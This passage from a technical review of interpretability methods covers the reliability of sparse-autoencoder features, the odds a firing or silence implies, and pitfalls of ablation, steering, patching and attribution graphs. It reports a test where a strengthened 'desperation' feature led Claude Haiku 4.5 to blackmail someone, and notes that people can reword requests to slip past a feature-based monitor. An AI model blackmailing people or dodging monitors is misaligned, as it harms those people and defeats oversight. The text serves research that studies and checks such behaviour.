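| After the feature stays silent | 33% | 0.05% |

When a feature that misses half of all cases fires, that can therefore be excellent evidence that its concept is present, though its silence is poor evidence that the concept is absent. When the feature for the rare concept stays silent, the chance that the concept is present is tiny, but mainly because it was already tiny.

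Higher sensitivity mainly makes silence more informative, while a lower false-firing rate mainly makes a firing more informative. If sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.99, a concept that starts at even odds has a 1% chance of being present after silence, instead of 33%, but its chance after a firing rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%. If the false-firing rate falls to 0.0001 instead, a firing raises the chance of the rare concept to 83%, but silence is no more informative than before. A firing makes a concept more likely than not only if the false-firing rate is below the sensitivity multiplied by the starting odds. For the rare concept, at a sensitivity of 0.5, that limit is about one in 2,000.

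Many features will have lower false-firing rates than this, but their concepts are often rarer too. In the million-feature SAE that Tian and colleagues examined most closely, about 107 features are active on a typical token. The average feature therefore fires on about one token in 10,000, and the average false-firing rate cannot be much higher, so a specificity of 99.99% is ordinary in such a dictionary. If a feature has that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and its concept occurs on one token in 100,000, the concept is present only about 5% of the time when the feature fires.

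The starting odds depend on how the researcher came to look at the input. Someone who writes a prompt about Dallas has good reason to expect the network to represent Texas before consulting any feature. Someone who searches millions of conversations for signs of deception starts with very low odds, so the same firing is much less convincing. It also matters whether errors are counted per token or per text. A feature that misfires independently on one token in a thousand has a 63% chance of misfiring at least once in a thousand-token text.

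Combining features can make silence more informative. If three features for the same concept each miss half of all cases, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a case only one time in eight. If the concept had a 50% chance of being present, silence from all three would lower that chance to about 11%. But misses often have a common cause. If an unusual phrasing or a foreign language silences all three features, their joint silence is little more informative than the silence of one.

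The calculation also treats every firing alike, although strong firings are usually more reliable than weak ones. More importantly, it estimates only whether the concept is present, and a feature can track a concept perfectly without affecting the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* with an example from neuroscience. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A 99.8% chance that a text is about Texas therefore does not measure how likely it is that a "Texas" feature influenced the answer.

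A feature's silence is equally limited evidence about the computation. When the "starts with S" feature stays silent on "short", a researcher cannot conclude that spelling played no part in the answer.

### Whether the model or the dictionary is wrong

Some misfires may accurately reflect a mistake in the model, as those of the "known answer" features perhaps did on the Karpathy prompt. Likewise, if a model has never learned that a certain small town is in Texas, a "Texas" feature that doesn't fire on the town's name describes the model correctly.

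According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat would be in a state that represents "cat or crumpled paper", and would have made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a "Texas" feature that fires on text about Oklahoma would mean "Texas or Oklahoma", and no feature could misfire.

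The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan use the idea of function to explain how a state can misrepresent. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function just as a heart can fail to pump. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it. A frog snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes, but snapping fed its ancestors only when the thing was food. She concludes that the frog's visual state represents food, even though it has never been a fully reliable sign of it.

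On these accounts, something can be unreliable and still be a representation. But it can be hard to say what its function is, as Dretske recognised. Certain ocean bacteria need low oxygen to survive, and they contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-poor sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Researchers face the same difficulty when choosing whether to label a feature "known answer" or "familiar name".

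Harding turns these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property, which researchers can check by training a probe to predict it.
- **Use:** The model uses this information for its task. If researchers remove the information and leave everything else as it was, the output should get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", for example, a model that has lost the distinction between singular and plural should hesitate between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not count.
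- **Misrepresentation:** The activations can be wrong about the property. If researchers correct the information on an input where the model has failed, the output should improve.

To illustrate the last condition, Harding supposes that BERT, an older Google language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher can change the activations until part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, while changing the outputs of other probes as little as possible. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a small network that might compare facial expressions. If part of the network misrepresents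 two inputs as the same, that may help explain a wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own and need not be a criterion for representation. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. Their criteria are instead accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They require accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help to explain its successes. A state has to be right fairly often, on questions the model should be able to answer, before it makes sense to call it a belief and its other cases mistakes. Similarly, a researcher who wants to blame the model for a feature's misfire first needs cases in which the feature's label was correct.

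Harding's test helps separate model errors from dictionary errors. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Karpathy prompt improved the output. This is roughly what the test predicts if the model had misrepresented its own knowledge, although a full test would also have to show that the intervention left other information intact. In the "short" example, the error is in the dictionary. The model already has the first letter right, so switching on the "starts with S" feature should not improve its spelling.

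We can therefore appeal to misrepresentation to excuse model errors but not dictionary errors. Only a state that the rest of the model uses can misrepresent the world. The feature is a researcher's measurement of that state, much as a thermometer reading measures body temperature. If a thermometer shows 39°C for a patient without a fever, the thermometer is wrong.

Even if the feature has a function of its own, since SAE training selected it, the label "starts with S" is still too broad. On Millikan's account, what a feature represents depends on what uses it. In an SAE, that is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation, and the decoder does this well for "short" using the more specific feature. By this standard, the "starts with S" feature's silence on "short" is not an error, and the feature represents something like "starts with S, but is not 'short'".

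A failed correction is weaker evidence than a successful one. If later layers read the information in a way the researcher's probes do not capture, the intervention can change the probes' predictions without changing what the model uses. Harding therefore recommends training several probes and checking that the intervention affects them all. If the model's output still does not improve, a dictionary error is more likely but not proven.

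### When a false simplification does no harm

Another way to defend an imperfect dictionary is to admit that it misdescribes the model and argue that this does not always matter. Scientists often use false descriptions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, but the law explains well enough how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many gases. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and some, including Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, have argued that they can contribute to understanding.

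*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses this idea to answer critics of explainable AI, the field that builds simple models to explain the decisions of complex ones. The critics object that a simple model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers a rationalisation rather than an explanation. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that fits a linear formula to a classifier's behaviour around one input. The objection applies equally to a transcoder, which also imitates the original model imperfectly and works differently from it.

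Fleisher replies that a model can be false in both of these ways and still provide understanding. He describes three benefits of idealisation, which are also signs that a falsehood is more than a mistake. Idealisation makes the explanation simple enough to grasp, shows what is irrelevant (for example, by setting the forces between molecules to zero), and draws attention to one causal pattern by leaving out others. For instance, to explain why vampire bats share food, one biological model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits each bat in the long run.

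These signs are not proof, and Fleisher acknowledges that it is trivial to build a simple model that is wrong. An explanation also needs the usual scientific support, such as successful predictions, and he concedes that many current methods may lack it. Different methods can disagree about which parts of an input mattered for the same decision.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a good idealisation from a deceptive one, starting from the principle that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature, because physicists can add terms for the interactions between molecules and confirm that they barely change the answer. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed the test. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from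 farms travelled much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Sullivan concludes that leading methods for explaining AI decisions often fail as idealisations too.

Fleisher and Sullivan both accept that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but their principles can lead to different judgments of the same diagram. Suppose a researcher leaves the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" out of the diagram. Fleisher allows an explanation to omit real causes to bring out one pattern, so the simpler diagram could still help someone understand that the model uses the state. Sullivan's principle is stricter and allows the omission only if the shortcut makes no difference to the result in question. If the question is whether the model would still answer "Austin" without the "Texas" features, the shortcut clearly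 could make a difference.

Whether an error in a single feature is acceptable also depends on the question. The legal side of one "Texas" feature is harmless in the Dallas example but could mislead in an explanation of how the model answers a question about Texan courts. Similarly, the gap at "short" is harmless in an explanation of how the model spells "sun". A general score for a dictionary therefore cannot show whether a particular error is acceptable.

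However, physicists chose to ignore the forces between molecules in the ideal gas law, and they know roughly when this is safe. Nobody chose the gaps in a dictionary, and researchers usually discover them one at a time. A physicist can also read a force set to zero as a flag that it is unimportant here, but a researcher who sees a feature at zero cannot tell whether its concept is irrelevant, absent, or present and missed. The defence from idealisation therefore works only after someone has checked that the omitted part does not change the answer to the question at hand. Without that check, a feature-based explanation could be more like the nitrogen model than the gas law.

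### What each use requires

To explain one output, a researcher needs features that were active on that input, labels that fit the features on that input, and evidence that the features affected the output. It does not matter if the features fail to fire on other inputs where their concept is present. A narrow label is often safer than a broad one because the researcher is claiming less. For example, "Texas as a US state" is a safer label than "Texas", and it is enough if the explanation only involves Texas as a state.

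To make a general claim about how a model handles harmful requests, a researcher has to show that the feature fires across the kinds of request the claim covers, in different wordings and languages, and that it plays the same role in each. High sensitivity alone does not show that the role is the same, since a feature could fire on every harmful request and affect the output on only some. If the feature covers only part of the range, the researcher can narrow the claim or look for other features that cover the rest.

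Both false alarms and misses matter when a feature is used for monitoring. Suppose a company uses the feature from the odds calculation to screen a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The feature flags 500 of the harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. This is quite useful for choosing what people should read, because they have to examine only about 1,500 requests, a third of which are harmful. But the feature is a poor safeguard, because it misses the other 500 harmful requests. It could also get worse in use, because people who want to avoid detection can try different wordings until one isn't flagged, and a sensitivity measured on ordinary text does not account for this.

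Claims that a concept is absent are the hardest to support. If the concept is equally likely to be present or absent, a feature needs a sensitivity of about 99% for its silence to lower the chance of presence to 1%. At a sensitivity of 86%, which is close to the average for the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries, the chance is still 12%. The true figure is probably higher, because the average comes from texts that resemble each feature's own examples. A researcher can make silence more informative by testing the feature on inputs that closely match the one in question but certainly contain the concept. If a "Texas" feature fires on 99 out of 100 such inputs, its silence on the original is good evidence that the text does not mention Texas. It is not evidence that the model made no use of Texas, because the model may have represented Texas without any mention of it in the text, and in a way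 that the feature misses.

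## Testing whether a feature affects what the model does

Two features can track the same concept and still differ in their effect on the answer, because later layers may not use one of them or may use it for something else. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal lab notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass. They found two transcoder features that fired on the same token of the prompt, had top examples about green, and directly promoted green-related words. The answer changed from "Green" to "Red" when the researchers suppressed one of these features, but stayed the same when they suppressed the other.

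The second feature fed mostly into features for hex codes, which represent colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The label "green" was accurate for both features, but it did not show which question each one helped to answer.

### Why a label can miss a feature's effect

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the true feature's position from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts on which each feature fires, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Given the features that each candidate feeds into as well, it scored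 0.381. The test was small, but the result suggests that a feature's examples are of little help in predicting its effect.

A feature can also affect words that its label never mentions. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 250 Gemma-2-2B features twice, once by the text that makes it fire and once by the words that become more likely when researchers strengthen it. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 features, and for 70.7% of those the two descriptions differed in meaning. Most of the differing descriptions were still related. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For 7% of the 215, the researchers found no connection. One of these features fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A researcher who knew only the label "progress"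 might not think to look for this feature when explaining why the model uses British forms.

The 70.7% depends on how finely one separates meanings, and it is not an error rate for labels. Liu and colleagues counted construction materials and "mortar" as the same concept but trucks and "freight" as different ones, and someone else could reasonably judge such pairs differently.

Better labels do not guarantee more useful features. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 SAEs trained on three models. For each SAE, the researchers measured how well a language model could use the features' labels to predict when they fire, and how well the features steered the output of the model the SAE was trained on. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs.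 When the researchers considered only features with a strong effect on the next token, the correlation disappeared.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers intervene on a feature in three main ways. Ablation removes the feature, usually by setting its strength to zero. Steering strengthens or weakens it, often by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. Patching gives it the strength it had on another prompt. Researchers can also patch a whole activation without using a dictionary.

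An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If e is the part it misses, the full activation is h = b + Dz + e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend leaving e in place when changing the feature strengths from z to z′:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

For a single feature with direction d, an ablation from strength 6 to 0 simply subtracts 6d from the activation.

The simpler method is to replace h with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, but this also deletes the error e. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 80%. Replacing the activation with its unedited reconstruction lowers this to 65%, and then ablating a "Texas" feature lowers it to 60%. A researcher who compares 60% with 80% will attribute a drop of 20 points to the feature, although 15 of them come from deleting e. Researchers can detect this problem with a null edit, which leaves all the feature strengths unchanged. The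 null edit has no effect if e is kept, because h′ = h, but it lowers the probability to 65% if e is deleted.

Keeping the error makes a negative result harder to interpret. If the SAE failed to capture some of what the model represents about Texas, that information is still in e, and the model can use it after the ablation.

### Why activation data cannot settle the question

Testing every feature by intervention is expensive, so researchers usually pick candidates by looking for features whose activity goes along with the behaviour they want to explain. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such data generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. In their simplest example, the activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output copies the second:

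h = (x, x), output = h₂

In the data, the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but raising it by 1 while leaving the second entry alone does not change the output, because the output copies the second entry. If the output copied the first entry instead, the data would look the same, but this intervention would raise the output by 1. Collecting more data would not distinguish the two cases, because the two entries never differ. The general proof uses the same idea. If an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, those activations carry no information about how the model will respond.

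Researchers who have the model can obtain the missing information from its gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. If F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then the predicted effect of editing one feature at one token is

(z′ − z) × (d · ∇F)

Backpropagation, the calculation that computes gradients during training, gives ∇F in one pass per prompt, which is enough to apply the formula to every feature in the dictionary.

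Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features for this kind of question by how their activity varied with the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. This feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted both results closely.

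The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases where the gradient did better, so the example does not show how often rankings fail. The 23rd-ranked feature also mattered less on other prompts. Ablating it raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462, and of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629.

The broader test covered single-feature ablations in four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which used the relationship between a feature's activity and the output, was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe could score below chance because it read only the last token. If the feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted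 as wrong. It predicted the opposite direction to the gradient for only 11% to 24% of the combinations of feature and task. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they disagreed with the gradient about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases.

### Features that match a concept but never fire

Some SAE features point in the right direction but have no activation to ablate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a tiny artificial network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal knew the true direction of each input, so he could find the SAE feature that matched it best and check whether that feature fired when the input was present.

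Ablating a feature and steering it can lead to opposite conclusions about what it affects. In one well-trained SAE, all 22 inputs had a closely matching feature, but two of these features never fired for their input. The network had stored some inputs in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one feature for each pair. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so the feature fired for only one input in the pair. Ablating it had no effect on the other input, because its strength was already zero, but steering it in the negative direction produced that input with very little effect on the rest.

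Bal also tested a deliberately degraded SAE and reports that up to 77% of its recovered features were inert in this sense. But that figure is 17 of all 22 best matches, including some too poor to count as recovered. In a later run with more tightly controlled computation, 18 inputs had a good enough match, and three of the matching features never fired.

These rates are weak evidence about language models because the experiment used one artificial network and the later run trained each SAE only once. Bal's check of a public SAE for GPT-2 covered 83 concepts at one layer. Only seven had a reasonably close match, even by a looser standard, and one of the seven matching features never fired. Checking that a feature was active is an easy and useful step before interpreting an ablation that had no effect.

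### Edits that open an unused route

An edit can also produce the expected answer in a way the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input. The first and third units hold the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no connection to it.

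Now run the network on the input 1 and patch it from a run on the input 5, along a direction that lies halfway between the first and second units. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second. The patch spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
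| Input 1, patched from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In an ordinary run, only the third unit carries the input to the output. The patched network still behaves exactly as if its input were 5, which makes the direction seem to carry the input too. This happens because the patch uses a difference in a unit that has no influence on the output to activate a unit that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. In a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching all the neurons increased it by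 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the model normally uses a direction for the task, patching should keep most of its effect after this removal. For a direction they trained in the main activation that passes between layers, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Not everyone accepts this reading. In the three-unit network, which route counts as real depends partly on how one describes the hidden layer, since rotating its axes swaps the two routes' roles. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the same rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute the GPT-2 interpretation.

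Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has three times the whole's effect, the rest must have twice that effect in the opposite direction. DAS usually trains directions to change the answer as much as possible, which favours such parts. When they trained it to match the effect of patching the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. Patching the whole activation is therefore a useful reference, and a larger effect than that is no extra evidence that a direction carries the concept.

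SAE training isn't optimized for a feature's effect on the output, so this problem should be less common for SAE features than for DAS directions. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and keeps the one that changes the answer most is selecting for that effect, which brings back some of the risk.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often produce activations unlike any in ordinary runs. They note that this is harmless when later layers ignore the difference, but not when it activates a hidden route that ordinary runs don't use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell which has happened. They planted routes in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions succeeded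 only through a planted route. Two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying these interventions. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted route tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did.

A check on later layers worked better. It limits each neuron there to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. When a planted route made individual neurons unusually active, the check ranked a success through that route as more suspicious than another success at least 82% of the time. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only their combination was unusual.

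Liu and Chen also applied the check to models without planted routes. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, fewer than 1% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in single neurons. In one grammar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but the researchers had deliberately kept DAS away from the directions the model normally uses. Hidden routes may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, although the check would miss those that use only unusual combinations of activity across neurons.

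### When other parts compensate

Ablations, by contrast, can make an important component look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same task in GPT-2 Small, three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help the model output the correct name. Removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as you would expect from their individual effects.

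*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this kind of compensation between attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of different models, although it was incomplete and varied a lot. Most of this evidence concerns heads, neurons and whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features also compensate for one another this way.

When one component is ablated, another can appear to compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that the second component may already have been opposing the first, rather than acting as a backup that turns on after damage. Suppose component A adds 3 to an answer's score and component B responds to A's signal by subtracting 1, for a net effect of 2. Ablating A removes its 3 points but also the signal that made B subtract 1, so the score falls by only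 2. B seems to have made up for part of the loss, although it followed the same rule before and after the ablation.

To test this, the researchers reduced the signal of important neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. If B were a backup that switched on, its contribution should have jumped at some point. They found that it usually changed in proportion to the signal:

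B's contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. The constant a is the part of B's contribution that does not depend on A. A negative slope γ means that B works against A. The researchers tested 81 downstream components across four models. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those 68. They had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these shares may not hold for other components.

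Under either explanation, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component did little in the ordinary run. One control is to ablate the suspected backups too. Gong and colleagues find candidate backups by measuring which components become more important after the first group is ablated. Another control is to hold the backups at their ordinary values during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method identified, the model's margin for the correct name fell sharply.

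### Edits that are too strong

Steering raises a different problem, because researchers can make a feature much stronger than it ever is in ordinary use. Goel and colleagues strengthened a feature related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test where the model could blackmail someone. The model normally refuses, but with the stronger feature it blackmailed the person. This shows that the feature can lead the model to blackmail when strengthened, but not that it has any such role at its normal strength.

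The effects of large edits are also harder to predict from the gradient than those of small ones. When Guo and colleagues shifted features by their highest observed strength, the gradient usually predicted the effect well. At five times that amount, the prediction was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features the statistical method had selected. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line relationship held only up to the value from the opposite prompt, after which the response levelled off.

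Researchers can reduce this problem by using replacement values from ordinary runs, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. Zero is an ordinary value for most SAE features because they are inactive on most texts. But setting every "Texas" feature to zero on a text about Dallas may put the model in a state it never otherwise reaches, so even zero may need checking. Using values from ordinary runs also doesn't rule out hidden routes. In the three-unit network, the patched value came from an ordinary run, but no input produces the resulting combination of values.

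A second control compares the edit with random edits of the same size. Suppose ablating a "Texas" feature lowers the probability of "Austin" from 80% to 30%. If subtracting a random vector of the same length lowers it only to 75%, the feature's direction clearly matters. If the random edit lowers it to 35%, most of the effect is probably general damage. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will barely overlap with anything the model uses. A harder test is to compare the edit with subtracting a vector of the same length along another active feature's direction.

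The third control measures outputs that the edit should not change. If ablating the "Texas" feature also stops the model from naming the capital of France, the feature's role in the Dallas answer may have little to do with Texas. Bal divides the effect on the intended output by the average effect on the others. In the artificial network, the median ratio for the well-trained SAE was 134. For the seven matched features in GPT-2, it was 1.6, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 5.3, so ablating them may have affected words for other concepts about as much as words for their own.

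## How feature errors add up in an explanation of a whole computation

An intervention tests one feature or one group of features, but an explanation of an answer links many. If each of four links is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 66% of the time. Real errors are less uniform. Some visibly break the chain, some hide a step, and some produce a convincing chain that the model does not use. The type of error depends largely on how researchers build the attribution graph.

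### Building an attribution graph

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which contain the neurons and process each token separately. The method in *Circuit Tracing* turns one run of such a model into a diagram in six steps:

1. Replace the neurons with transcoder features. The researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of every MLP layer from there on.
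2. Run the original model on the prompt, record how strongly each token attends to the others, and hold these attention patterns fixed.
3. Add an error node wherever the features' combined output differs from the true output of an MLP layer. The node supplies exactly the missing part, but it has no label and no inputs.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later one.
5. Prune the nodes and links that have little influence on the answer.
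6. Group features that play similar roles.

After step 3, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds for only one input, since the errors differ from input to input. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

Step 4 uses a simple formula. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

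contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of the source and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection, added up over all direct routes between the two. With attention fixed, contributions simply add up, and their sum decides whether the target fires.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 5. Its weight is 0.8 to a "Texas" feature and 0.2 to the answer "Austin", and the weight from "Texas" to "Austin" is 0.5. Ignoring thresholds and constants, the contributions are:

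| Link | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 5 × 0.8 | 4 |
| Texas → Austin | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Dallas → Austin | 5 × 0.2 | 1 |

"Austin" gets a score of 3, 2 of which comes through the "Texas" feature. The graph therefore predicts that setting this feature to zero would lower the score to 1.

A real graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the links, while keeping roughly 80% of the influence on the answer.

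### How each kind of error appears

Now suppose the dictionary has no "Texas" feature. The transcoder's output lacks what "Texas" would have added, so an error node adds it instead. "Austin" still scores 3, with 1 from "Dallas" and 2 from the error node. Because the error node has no inputs, those 2 points can't be traced back any further, and the only visible chain goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Anyone who overlooked the error node would conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

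Feature errors can ruin a whole graph. *Circuit Tracing* describes a model refusing a request, written in garbled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

Feature errors can also leave a finding ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. After a line ending in "grab it", for example, "rabbit" features were active at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

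If a feature fires although nothing in the model corresponds to it, the error node cancels its effect. For example, if a "Mexico" feature wrongly adds 1.5 to "Austin", the error node adds −1.5, so the total stays correct. If pruning or a simplified diagram drops the error node, "Mexico" looks like a real cause.

Suppressed features are harder to notice because the graph includes only active ones. Suppose a "decline to answer" feature receives +3 by default and −5 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total is −2, so it is inactive and neither link appears, even though the suppression may be why the model answers. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, they compare the prompt with a similar one that activates the feature, as they did when studying hallucinations.

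The graph also doesn't explain the attention patterns, which it treats as fixed. In one example, a model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

A coarse label does its damage even when every link is accurate. In a graph for 36 + 59, the researchers at first took one kind of feature to detect sums ending in 5, judging by the texts on which it fired. It actually fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. With the wrong label, the model would seem to get from the two numbers to the last digit of their sum in one step, which no single feature can do. The feature's score is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second,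 so

score(1 + 4) + score(2 + 3) = score(1 + 3) + score(2 + 4)

If a feature that fires whenever its score is positive fires on both sums on the left, it must also fire on at least one of the sums on the right, neither of which is 5. The model therefore needs features for particular pairs of digits before it can have a general feature for the sum, and the wrong label would hide this stage. The researchers could catch the mistake because they could plot the feature's strength on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can plot a "harmful request" feature on every possible input.

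### What grouping repairs and what it permits

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features strengthen the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one group.

Grouping features is a sensible remedy for feature splitting. It also helps with absorption if the group includes the specific feature that fires in place of the general one. For example, a group containing a general "Texas" feature and a narrower one is still active when only the narrower one fires. However, grouping cannot recover anything in an error node.

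Grouping features also gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The researchers grouped features by the texts on which they fire, by their effects on the output or by their links, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, and found no automatic method that covered every case. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. That is defensible, since the feature did fire on his name in this prompt. But an analyst who favours a particular explanation could use the same freedom to include features that fit it and leave out those that don't.

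A group can also hide opposing effects among its features. If one "Texas" feature adds 3 to "Austin" and another subtracts 2, the diagram shows only a contribution of 1. The researchers generally avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic clustering method to save labour. Such a method would also limit the analyst's freedom in grouping features, but only if the analyst chose its settings before seeing the graph.

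The final diagrams omit still more, including features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that a prompt is about mathematics. For this reason, *Circuit Tracing* does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain.

### What the scores measure

The most demanding test removes the error nodes and lets the transcoder's mistakes accumulate. When the researchers did this with a small 18-layer research model and a transcoder of 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they had kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own task prompts. Each figure applies to a particular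 combination of model, transcoder and prompts.

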